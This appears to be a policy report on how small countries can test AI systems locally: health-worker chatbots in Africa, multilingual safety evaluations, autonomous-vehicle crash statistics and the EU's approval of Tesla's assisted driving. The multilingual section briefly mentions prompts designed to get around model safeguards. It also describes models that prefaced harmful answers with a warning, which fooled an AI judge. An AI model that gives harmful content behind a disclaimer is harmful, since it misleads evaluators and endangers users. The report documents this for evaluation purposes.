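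The academic doctors had only the written notes. If a health worker forgets to ask about a symptom, the plan can be complete and sensible but still wrong, and neither the model nor a distant reviewer can detect the mistake. When Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the symptoms the clinic's doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers and the doctors.

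The Nigerian trial was small and used a prototype, and the health workers would have referred most of the patients to a doctor anyway. Newer models may give better advice. But the Kenyan experts who found better diagnoses also judged from notes, so their finding is weaker evidence of better care than it first appears.

Both trials also raise doubts about relying on health workers to catch bad advice. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red warning and judged only 4.2 percent of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But in 72 percent of cases, they disagreed with the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice.

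The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a much larger project in January 2026, according to The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty organisation. They plan to invest $50 million to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. The foundation and two partners have since committed $60 million to evaluating health care AI in poorer countries.

### Accuracy in Kinyarwanda

Rwanda also has the best public test of how well language models answer health workers in a local language. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts. For about 500 of these questions, experts graded answers from five models and from Rwandan doctors and nurses, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures.

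With questions in English, the best models scored about 4.5, and one of them, Gemini 2, beat the doctors by 0.83 points on average. With questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models lost an average of 0.15 points and still beat the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. An average over several models would not have shown this failure, so a ministry has to test the exact model it plans to use.

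The small loss is encouraging, but the test was easier than real work. The health workers were trained to ask complete questions, which they recorded by voice. Nurses removed 1,534 unclear or incomplete questions, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. In a village, the model would receive unclear questions and uncorrected transcripts. The graders also seemed to favour long, structured answers, which may explain part of the models' lead over busy clinicians who wrote a few lines.

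Cost is hardly an obstacle. A Kinyarwanda answer used 30 percent more tokens, the pieces of text companies charge for, but still cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's answer.

### Safety behaviour in other languages

A chatbot should also decline harmful requests and protect private information, whatever language the user writes in. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this by government institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes gave two models prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People fluent in each language then judged the answers.

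Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results. But on privacy, the models did better in some other languages than in English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in one category, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

Nonsense and invented facts were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One answer to a question in Telugu switched to English and began discussing an unrelated actress. Such an error is a nuisance in a general chatbot but could be dangerous in advice about a child's medicine.

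The institutes also tried using another AI model as the judge. Its ratings differed from the human judges' on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information anyway, which the AI judge accepted because of the warning. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* also reports that people who knew the languages caught errors in the automated scores. An AI judge can sort thousands of answers cheaply, but a ministry shouldn't approve a chatbot on the judge's scores alone.

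Translated test questions can also fail because local laws or products are different. Canadian testers judging the Cantonese answers by Canadian law found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. A medical question about a drug that local pharmacies don't sell would be just as useless. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test questions in 2026 and found that most came from an English-speaking perspective and often missed local ways of speaking and local kinds of harm.

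Both models in the joint test, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, are now old. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and have probably narrowed the gap, but there is no good public figure for how far. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still warned that safety training can weaken in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. The gap was already small with models from early 2025 for everyday medical questions in a language like Kinyarwanda. A ministry has to measure the gap for safeguards and for languages with far fewer speakers.

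### A local test

A ministry can combine the better parts of these studies into a test that puts no patient at risk. In Rwanda, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned such a test, based on 800 consultations with community health workers. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) calls it a "silent" trial because the model's answers don't affect anyone's care. An expert panel judges afterwards whether the model would have referred the right patients. A test like this has six parts.

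Testers should take patients in the order they arrive at the clinics that will use the tool, including at least one clinic with old equipment and no specialist. They should keep blurred photographs and confused questions in the sample. To test chatbots, they should start by asking nurses which ones the nurses already use.

The reference standard should be a laboratory test where one exists. Otherwise, a doctor should examine the same patient without seeing the model's answer. Doctors make mistakes, so a second doctor should settle disagreements between the first and the model. In China, two eye doctors rechecked a sample of the images on which a model and human graders disagreed, because some of the model's apparent errors could have been the graders' mistakes (*Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*). A few cases where the doctor and the model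 agree also need rechecking, since both can make the same mistake.

The ministry should use WHO's procedure to set the threshold for software that gives a score. A chatbot gives no score, but the ministry can still decide how readily the chatbot refers people to a clinic, for example by telling it to refer every baby with a fever.

**Language.** Native speakers should write about 200 questions the way patients talk, with dialect, spelling mistakes and words borrowed from other languages. In parts of Africa, for instance, people say "malaria" for almost any fever. The model should answer each question in both the local language and English, and local nurses should mark the dangerous answers in both sets. If 4 of the English answers and 14 of the local ones are dangerous, the average scores might be close, but the ministry has found a serious problem. The speakers should also try some requests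 that the chatbot ought to decline.

To test offline use, testers should switch off the connection in the middle of a consultation. The screen should make clear that no advice is coming, because a nurse who is used to a green signal may mistake a blank space for approval. If a smaller model on the device then takes over, it should undergo the same test, given Meditron's failure in Kinyarwanda.

**Referral capacity.** Health services should count the available appointments before choosing the tool's settings. Suppose the invented island has 20,000 people with diabetes and one eye doctor, who can see 1,000 referrals a year. At Thailand's referral rate of 31.5 percent, screening everyone would produce 6,300 referrals, more than six years of work. The island could screen about 3,200 people a year, starting with those at highest risk, or train nurses to retake bad photographs. It should also find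 out which patients reach the doctor. In northern India, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* used phone calls to patients a month after screening to check this.

A simpler tool is worth testing alongside the AI. Rwanda has tried an offline app that guides community health workers through fixed questions. In one district, the share of patients they referred fell from 79.8 to 32.5 percent, according to *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases*. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the patients who were not referred were seriously ill. That is also the first thing to check if a chatbot cuts referrals.

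### When the alternative is no clinician

Many people who work in poor countries think this caution is misplaced. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For a mother four hours from the nearest clinic, the alternative to a chatbot may be a neighbour's guess. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that better access to care is where AI may help most. The models in Rwanda gave better written answers than the clinicians, at less than a thousandth of the cost. If the ministry spends two years on tests, some people the tool would have saved will die.

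This is a strong argument for accepting a less accurate tool than a city hospital would. It doesn't show that the tool helps, because people without a clinician still make decisions themselves. Suppose 100 children in a remote district fall seriously ill, and a chatbot would recognise 80 of them. If parents now take 60 to hospital, following the chatbot would get 20 more there. If parents already take 90, following it would get 10 fewer there. The ministry therefore can't tell from the chatbot's accuracy alone whether it would save or lose lives in a particular district.

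The argument also applies to fewer deaths than one might expect. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system, according to Agweyu and colleagues. For those patients, the alternative is a tired clinical officer working without the tool, and the Kenyan trial found no clear benefit over that alternative.

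Where patients have nobody else to ask, a ministry can reasonably start with advice whose mistakes do the least harm. A chatbot can tell people to see a nurse, since an unnecessary visit wastes a day. It should tell people to stay at home only after it has passed a local test, because that advice can kill someone who is sick. The test needn't take two years or cost much. Having two graders assess each of 800 consultations would cost about $15,000 at the $9.17 per answer that graders earned in Rwanda.

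## Working out how much local evidence is enough

A trial would need about 139,000 patients to show whether an AI assistant reduces treatment failures in Kenyan primary care, and road deaths are far rarer than treatment failures. A simple rule gives the distance a system must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Driving that far in a small country can take many years, so the regulator has to combine a little local evidence with a lot from elsewhere, and work out how much weight to give the evidence from elsewhere.

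### The rule of three

If a fleet drives n km without a certain event, such as a death, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of that event is below 3/n per km. At a true rate of r per km, the chance of no events in n km is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the fleet would have had at least a 95 percent chance of an event. The same rule gives the bound of 1.9 deaths per million flight hours for Zipline's drones.

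If human drivers have a rate of 4 deaths per billion km, a system has to drive 750 million km without a death to show that it is at least as safe. At Finland's official 2021 rate of 4.7, reported by the International Transport Forum (ITF), the distance falls to about 640 million km.

Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, counts about 6,500 cars in the country that could run Tesla's FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system. If each drove 15,000 km a year with the system always on, they would cover 97.5 million km a year and reach 750 million km in nearly eight years. Covering the distance needed at the official death rate would take six and a half years, but that rate is old. Road deaths in Finland fell from 225 in 2021, according to ITF's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025), to 180 in 2025, according to Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December*.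 If traffic hasn't changed, the rate is now about 3.8 deaths per billion km and the cars would need just over eight years.

The wait would probably be longer. If drivers used the system for only a quarter of their driving, it would take four times as long. Tesla would also change the software many times in eight years, so the record would combine results from many versions. And because a driver supervises, a clean record would show that the driver and the system are safe together, but it would be weak evidence that the system is safe alone.

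Finland would learn almost nothing about a system's safety from a single year without a death. At the 2021 rate, human drivers would have a 63 percent chance of covering the same distance without a death, and a system twice as deadly would still have a 40 percent chance.

This argument about mileage comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish reliability before launch. Waymo has since driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so the argument is now much weaker in the cities where Waymo operates, but it still holds wherever a system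 has hardly driven.

The rule is also hard for good systems to meet. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of finishing the required distance without a death. One twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. A single death in Finland would raise the required distance there from 640 million km to about a billion. The distance is longest in countries with safe roads. It is 1.6 billion km at Norway's rate of 1.9 deaths per billion km, compared with about 385 million km at the American rate of 7.8.

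### What distant kilometres are worth

A developer's record from elsewhere may be long, but most of it usually comes from the wrong kind of road. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. The regulator sorts the driving into types, such as two-lane rural roads and everything else, and gives each type a weight:

weight = share of local driving / share of test driving

Counting each test crash and each test kilometre at its weight gives an estimate of the crash rate for the local mix of roads. But the estimate now depends heavily on the few kilometres with large weights, which makes it less precise. The *effective sample size* is the distance in the local mix that would give about the same precision:

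effective km = test km / sum over road types of (local share² / test share)

A developer might have 100 million test km, 1 percent of them on two-lane rural roads, and plan to deploy in a country where such roads carry 80 percent of the driving. To match the country's mix of roads, each rural test kilometre gets a weight of 80 and each other kilometre about 0.2. The average weight over the country's driving is 0.8²/0.01 + 0.2²/0.99, or about 64, so the 100 million km provide about as much evidence as 1.6 million km driven on that mix of roads.

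| Share of test km on rural roads | Weight of a rural km | Worth of 100 million test km |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1.6 million km |
| 10% | 8 | 15.5 million km |
| 40% | 2 | 60 million km |
| 80% | 1 | 100 million km |

In the first row, another 100 million km of city driving would increase the record's worth by only about 500 km, while another 1 million km of rural driving would double it.

The formula assumes that crashes are about equally common on both types of road. If they were twice as common on rural roads, the record would be worth 1.4 million km, so the assumption matters little here. For deaths, it is simpler to look at the rural driving directly. One million rural km without a death shows only that the rural death rate is below 3 per million km, a limit about 640 times Finland's average.

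Weights correct only for differences in how often the system meets each condition. They can't correct for a condition the system never met in testing, because its test share is zero. They also work only if a kilometre of two-lane road is as difficult in Arizona as in Finland. Splitting "rural road" into dry and icy might show that nearly every test kilometre was dry, which would sharply reduce the effective sample size. A developer who wants a flattering figure will prefer broad categories, so the regulator should choose the categories, using its own list of local conditions.

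### Matching the human drivers

A fleet's crash rate also needs to be compared with a fair human crash rate. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues warn against comparing a local fleet with national averages, because those averages include roads the fleet never uses.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, solve this by applying importance weights to human crash rates. They divided three American counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each, and weighted each cell by the miles Waymo's cars drove there. This estimates how often people would have crashed if they had driven where Waymo did. In San Francisco, the weighting raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles. Depending on crash severity, the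 adjusted rate was 10 to 47 percent higher in San Francisco and 12 to 20 percent higher in Phoenix's county. In Los Angeles it ranged from 7 percent lower to 34 percent higher.

The adjustment can raise or lower the human crash rate because robotaxis don't always drive in the hardest places. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, and the adjustment lowered the human rate there. Waymo also drove 40.5 percent of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers, and adjusting for time of day raised the human rate of non-fatal crashes by 5 to 16 percent.

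Chen and colleagues all worked for Waymo, and most of their adjustments make the company look better. The method is still sound, and Waymo publishes its miles and the human crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

A comparison with human drivers also has to count the same thing on both sides. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company reports every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so comparing its count with the 1.9 would make its vehicles look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are. The Finnish calculation has the same weakness. If fatal crashes there involved 1.5 vehicles on average and killed one person each, the Tesla cars would need a third less distance to match human drivers.

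Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that people don't report about 32 percent of crashes with injuries. A regulator comparing the two groups can correct for this difference or count only crashes severe enough that people nearly always report them.

In a small country, the death rate for human drivers is itself uncertain. Iceland's road deaths rose from 8 in 2023 to 13 in 2024, which could easily be chance, so the benchmark should cover five or ten years. ITF has deaths per kilometre for only 22 countries, because few others measure how far people drive. In countries that don't, a sample of odometer readings from vehicle inspections or insurers is an inexpensive way to start.

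### Waymo's results

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, chance is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury.

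| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the percentage in the last column depends largely on how often human drivers crash. A country with unusually safe drivers can't expect an 82 percent reduction, even if the cars drive there exactly as they do in Phoenix.

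An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), supports the overall finding. Working with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below the human rate.

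The choice of benchmark still matters a great deal. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate Waymo uses. Their rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo's covers only the city, gives more weight to its busiest parts and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Both comparisons favour the robotaxis, but a regulator should ask to see more than one benchmark.

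Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Rural robotaxis would probably drive even more empty miles, so a regulator there should also calculate injuries per passenger trip.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistical test. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, about 0.022 fatal crash involvements per million miles, we would expect about six involvements over the distance Waymo has driven. A published count would already be informative, especially if it were zero.

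### Why the results don't carry over to rural roads

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little or no snow. None of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, while about a fifth of the human drivers' crashes did, most likely because the Waymo cars drove little on such roads. But according to Global NCAP's *Global Road Deaths Falling But Most Countries Off Track*, more people die on rural roads than on urban roads and motorways combined in the countries ITF covers, because speeds are higher, help takes longer to arrive and mistakes are more likely to be fatal.

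The results are more mixed when broken down by type of crash. On Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 54 single-vehicle crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo had none. That is encouraging for rural roads, where many deaths begin with a car leaving its lane. For head-on crashes, the figures are 13 for human drivers and 9 for Waymo, a difference that chance could explain. Head-on crashes at 55 mph are among the worst dangers of a two-lane road, and nine crashes on city streets are little evidence of how well the cars would avoid them.

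Repeating the location matching on minor rural roads would also be difficult, because the American traffic data that Chen and colleagues used have no road-by-road figures for those roads.

Waymo argues that good results after each expansion give confidence in its methods for approving the next one. That argument is persuasive for a sixth American city, since the injury rate has stayed between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in five rather different places. The record is also a good reason to allow a supervised trial in a district of gravel roads, but it is not a basis for estimating the crash rate there.

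### Ways round small numbers

Regulators have several ways to learn more from limited driving, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

The most common way to reduce the miles needed is to count less severe events. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches them on injuries by driving 0.8 million miles without an injury crash. To show the same for deaths, it would need almost 140 million miles without a death. Counting injuries instead works only if fewer injuries mean proportionately fewer deaths. That may be roughly true within one city, but not for a system that avoids minor collisions and occasionally fails at high speed. It also stops being true when a fleet moves from 25 mph streets to 55 mph roads, because the same mistake is much more likely to kill.

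A health ministry that can't enrol 139,000 patients also needs a substitute measure, such as the number of laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The Nigerian trial is a reason not to use experts' opinions of written notes instead.

*Bayesian borrowing* starts from the evidence elsewhere and updates it with local results. In its simplest form, the regulator counts distant evidence at a discount a, between 0 and 1:

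combined rate = (a × crashes elsewhere + local crashes) / (a × km elsewhere + local km)

Suppose a system had 40 injury crashes in 100 million km elsewhere and 2 in its first million km locally, and a is the weight given to the distant record. With a = 1, the combined rate is 0.42 per million km, barely above the distant rate of 0.4. With a = 0.01, it is 1.2. With a = 0, the regulator ignores the distant record and gets 2. The method assumes that the places are as similar as a implies, which no formula can prove. The effective sample size gives a sensible ceiling for a. If 100 million distant km provide as much information as 1.6 million local km, a shouldn't be above 0.016. The regulator should choose a before the local trial starts, because afterwards people will know which value gives the result they want.

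Scenario tests create the dangerous situation on purpose. The rule of three also applies to them, so 300 passes of a foam cow without a collision show that the car fails less than 1 percent of the time. The regulator then has to multiply that rate by how often cars meet cattle. On the invented island, with 12 encounters per 1,000 km, a 1 percent failure rate would mean a collision every 8,300 km. To show that collisions happen less than once per million km, the developer would need 36,000 clean passes. The calculation also assumes that foam cows on a test track are as hard to avoid as real ones at dusk, and that the tests cover every important hazard.

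Simulation makes 36,000 passes practical, but the results are reliable only if the simulated animals, sensors and road surface behave like real ones. The developer can check part of this by simulating the 300 track passes and comparing where the car brakes with where it braked on the track. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and simulated them with its software replacing each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes can't reveal kinds of crash that only automated cars would have.

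The most direct remedy is for countries to pool their data. Ten countries with fleets the size of Finland's could together drive 640 million km in about eight months. About fourteen trials the size of Kenya's would reach 139,000 patients. Pooling depends on the countries using the same software, counting events in the same way and having similar conditions. Finland would learn more about ice from Norway and Sweden than from Spain. The partners should publish each country's results as well as the total, because a good average can hide poor performance in one country.

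### What the island could learn in a year

Suppose the island's regulator allows 20 robotaxis that each drive 200 km a day, so the fleet drives 1.46 million km a year. The island's human drivers are involved in 2 injury crashes per million km and 10 fatal crashes per billion km.

A trial would quickly expose a very dangerous system. If the robotaxis caused injuries ten times as often as human drivers do, the fleet would have a 95 percent chance of at least one injury crash within 150,000 km, or about five weeks. Safety drivers would prevent some crashes, so the regulator would also need to count the takeovers that probably avoided one.

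Showing that the system is good takes longer. A year without an injury crash would just about show that the robotaxis match human drivers on injuries. But even a system with half the human injury-crash rate has only a 23 percent chance of going a year without one. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand how to treat one or two injury crashes, and perhaps plan for a second year.

The fleet would need to drive 300 million km to provide local proof about deaths, which would take about 205 years, so a regulator that demanded this proof would in effect be refusing the system permanently. The only practical basis for a judgement about deaths is a combination of scenario tests of the worst hazards, simulation, and evidence from other countries, which should be given less weight than local evidence.

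## Relying on another country's approval

Small countries end up with systems that nobody has validated for their conditions, mostly through ordinary car imports, because the importing country checks brakes, lights and paperwork but hardly ever the driving software. When a regulator makes a separate decision about a new system, as Finland did with Tesla's driver assistance in 2026, it looks at local conditions more closely but may still accept the system while important local questions are unanswered.

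### What the certificate covers

In the European Union, an authority in one member state tests a new car and issues its type approval, and the other 26 countries must then admit the car. Estonia can't ask for a gravel-road test of a car that Spain has approved under the ordinary rules. Estonia can step in only if it finds a serious risk or a breach of the rules.

The United States does not issue such a certificate. American manufacturers certify their own cars and the government checks them afterwards, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, can investigate a defect and order a recall. But no federal standard measures how well software drives, so a country that accepts cars built to American standards gets no official assessment of their driving software.

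RDW also warns that European and American Teslas run different software versions, which aren't directly comparable. Tesla's American safety statistics and American crashes are therefore both weaker evidence about how safe the European system is.

More than 50 countries, including Japan, South Africa and Nigeria, belong to a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approvals. Each member chooses which of the agreement's regulations to apply, and must accept the approvals other members issue under those regulations. The United States hasn't joined.

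The UN forum adopted two versions of its rules on automated driving in June 2026, one for the 1958 agreement and one that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. Regulations under the 1958 agreement usually take effect six or seven months after adoption, so the first approvals are likely in 2027. These approvals will cover the vehicle and the developer's safety argument. National traffic law will still determine whether and where a vehicle may drive without a driver, so a small country could accept an approval and still keep the vehicles off its gravel roads.

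### The exemption for new technology

Traficom lists three ways in which Tesla's system didn't fit the existing European rules. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on all kinds of roads, but the rules so far allow this only on motorways. The car may follow the speed of other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. And Tesla uses a single end-to-end network, whereas the rules are written for systems with separate functions for steering, braking and so on.

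Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation allows exemptions for such cases:

1. The manufacturer applies to one national authority and submits evidence that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require.
2. The authority may grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country, and asks the European Commission to authorise it for the whole EU.
3. Other countries may recognise the provisional approval on their own territory while they wait.
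4. A committee of member states, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, votes. Approval needs 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
5. If the committee agrees, the approval becomes valid everywhere in the EU. If it refuses, the national approvals lapse after six months, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

Ford used the same article for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. After a yes vote, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology.

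### The Dutch approval

RDW approved Tesla's system, then called FSD (Supervised), on 10 April 2026. It had tested the system for more than a year and a half on its own track and on public roads. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps ignoring warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW concluded that this monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and that using it correctly contributes to road safety.

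The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, replied that no public evidence supports the claimed benefit. In a letter to transport ministers, it said that independent research has found no safety gain from this kind of assisted driving beyond what the crash-avoidance features already required by EU law provide. It also pointed to two open US investigations, one into cars that ran red lights.

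The investigations concern the American software, so they are not conclusive here. But knowing that testing lasted a year and a half doesn't tell a foreign regulator how the software performed. The regulator would still need the results for each local condition. The Netherlands is flat, with mild winters and well-marked roads, so even an excellent Dutch result would leave most of the local conditions on a Finnish regulator's list untested.

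### Which countries recognised it

Lithuania was the first country to follow the Netherlands in approving Tesla's self-driving system, and Estonia was the second, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves Tesla’s self-driving system for its roads*. Belgium and Denmark had joined them by mid-June, and Croatia now allows the system too. Belgium was more cautious than a country giving outright approval, as its Flemish region authorised a testing programme, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026).

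Most of the countries that allowed the system early were small. After Finland joined in November, eleven EU countries allowed it, but together they had a little over 15 percent of the EU's population, according to *Tesla obtient un feu vert temporaire en Finlande* (Loupia, 2026). They averaged about 1.4 percent each, compared with 3.7 percent across all EU members. By early December, Italy had become the twelfth country to allow the system and the first large one.

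All the countries on the list relied on the same Dutch approval, so the list is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A ministry considering recognition should ask each earlier country what it tested itself. If none of them tested anything, twelve approvals are little more evidence of safety than one.

Some countries also relied on the driver's legal responsibility. An Estonian official told Just Auto that the country had worried about speeding but approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority likewise said drivers must keep to the speed limit. The driver's responsibility determines who is fined for speeding, but it doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance.

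### The Nordic objections

Emails obtained by journalists show that regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway raised concerns about Tesla's system. Five days after the Dutch approval, a Swedish official wrote that they were "quite surprised" that Tesla let it exceed speed limits, according to Electrek. The regulators also asked whether it was safe on icy roads and whether drivers could get around the checks that stop them from using a phone.

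The speeding came from a setting that let the driver choose a margin of up to 50 percent above the detected limit. Tesla argued that the car might misread a limit and drive too slowly, and that never exceeding the limit can disrupt traffic. The second point has some support, since queues built up behind Ohio's vans because they never exceeded the limit. But Traficom noted that speeding is very common in Finland, so many owners would probably use the margin.

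On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, a 50 percent margin allows 120 km/h. On smooth ice, a car may slow by only about 1 m/s² , so it would need about 250 metres to stop from 80 km/h and more than 550 metres from 120 km/h.

Ice also makes it harder for the driver to take over. Drivers using ordinary driver assistance already have their hands on the wheel, but a driver using Tesla's system may first have to reach for a wheel that is turning by itself while the car is sliding. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres for every second this takes. Traficom added that some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip.

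Traficom was also worried about overtaking. Many Finnish main roads have one lane in each direction, with bends and hills that block the view. Tesla's manual warns that the system doesn't work at its best on sharply curving roads, yet the software is designed to overtake there. If a Tesla at 100 km/h has to gain 100 metres on a truck at 80 km/h to pass it, overtaking takes 18 seconds. In that time, the Tesla and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 500 metres, so the road has to be clear for a kilometre, about five times the distance that Iowa's van needed for its left turn.

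In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) urged the member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut in the margin from 50 to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). On the road with the 80 km/h limit, the highest setting now allows 88 km/h, and at that speed the car needs about 300 metres to stop on ice. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts.

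In the autumn, Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving in favour of Tesla Assisted Driving, made the attention warnings come earlier and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The last change will hardly matter in Finland, where the highest speed limit is 120 km/h.

### Finland's decision

Traficom recognised the Dutch provisional approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system on 10 November and announced it the next day. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) is the fullest English account. Traficom warned that snow, slush, road dirt and complex traffic can interfere with the system. It added that recognition in November gives owners time to learn the system before the hardest winter conditions.

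Before Finland recognised the system, Tesla's own drivers had tried it on Finnish roads under test permits that Traficom had granted for several years. By June, Traficom's overall view was positive. It had found that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, reacts faster in many situations and doesn't need lane markings. Traficom took seven months to decide, discussed the documents with Tesla and RDW, and recognised a more cautious version than the one Estonia and Lithuania had accepted in the spring.

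The case against the decision starts from Traficom's statement that the driver's supervision is the system's main safeguard. Tesla's test drivers knew the system's weaknesses and were paid to watch for them. Their drives are weak evidence of how an ordinary owner will react on a dark, slushy road after an hour without a mistake by the car. The changes reported so far deal mainly with speed, attention and the name, and none concerns overtaking on two-way roads or the handover on ice. Owners who learn the system this November will in effect do part of the local validation.

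Both points are fair, and the small number of cars makes the decision easier to defend. The 6,500 compatible Teslas that Traficom counted in June were 0.24 percent of Finland's cars. BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* gives a later figure of 8,000 to 9,000. With that many cars, it would take about six years instead of eight to show that the fleet matches human drivers on deaths. But none of this would justify removing the driver, who is the main safeguard. If Tesla applied to run the same cars in Finland with nobody at the wheel, the regulator would have to reassess from the start how they handle ice and overtaking.

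### The pending vote

The EU committee discussed Tesla's assisted-driving system at two meetings without voting. The next meeting moved from 1 to 7 December and then to 15 December, and its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but according to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, everyone involved still considers further technical changes necessary.

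France has said it will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If all twelve countries that allow the system also vote in favour, the proposal would have the support of 13 countries with about 44 percent of the EU's population. It would still need at least two more countries and another 21 percent of the population, which Spain, Poland and Romania together could provide.

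Even the twelve countries are not certain to vote yes. Finland says that its recognition doesn't commit it to voting yes, and Estonia had not decided how to vote when its official spoke to Just Auto. A country can withdraw its own recognition if problems appear, but if the EU vote passes, the approval becomes valid in all 27 countries, including those that voted against it. Sweden, with about 2 percent of the EU's population, may oppose the system and still have to admit it.

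### New Zealand's list of foreign standards

New Zealand doesn't mass-produce cars, so it doesn't run its own type-approval system for them. Its rules list the foreign standards it accepts for each part of a vehicle, including European, Japanese, Australian and American ones. When a car enters the country, an inspector checks its papers and condition.

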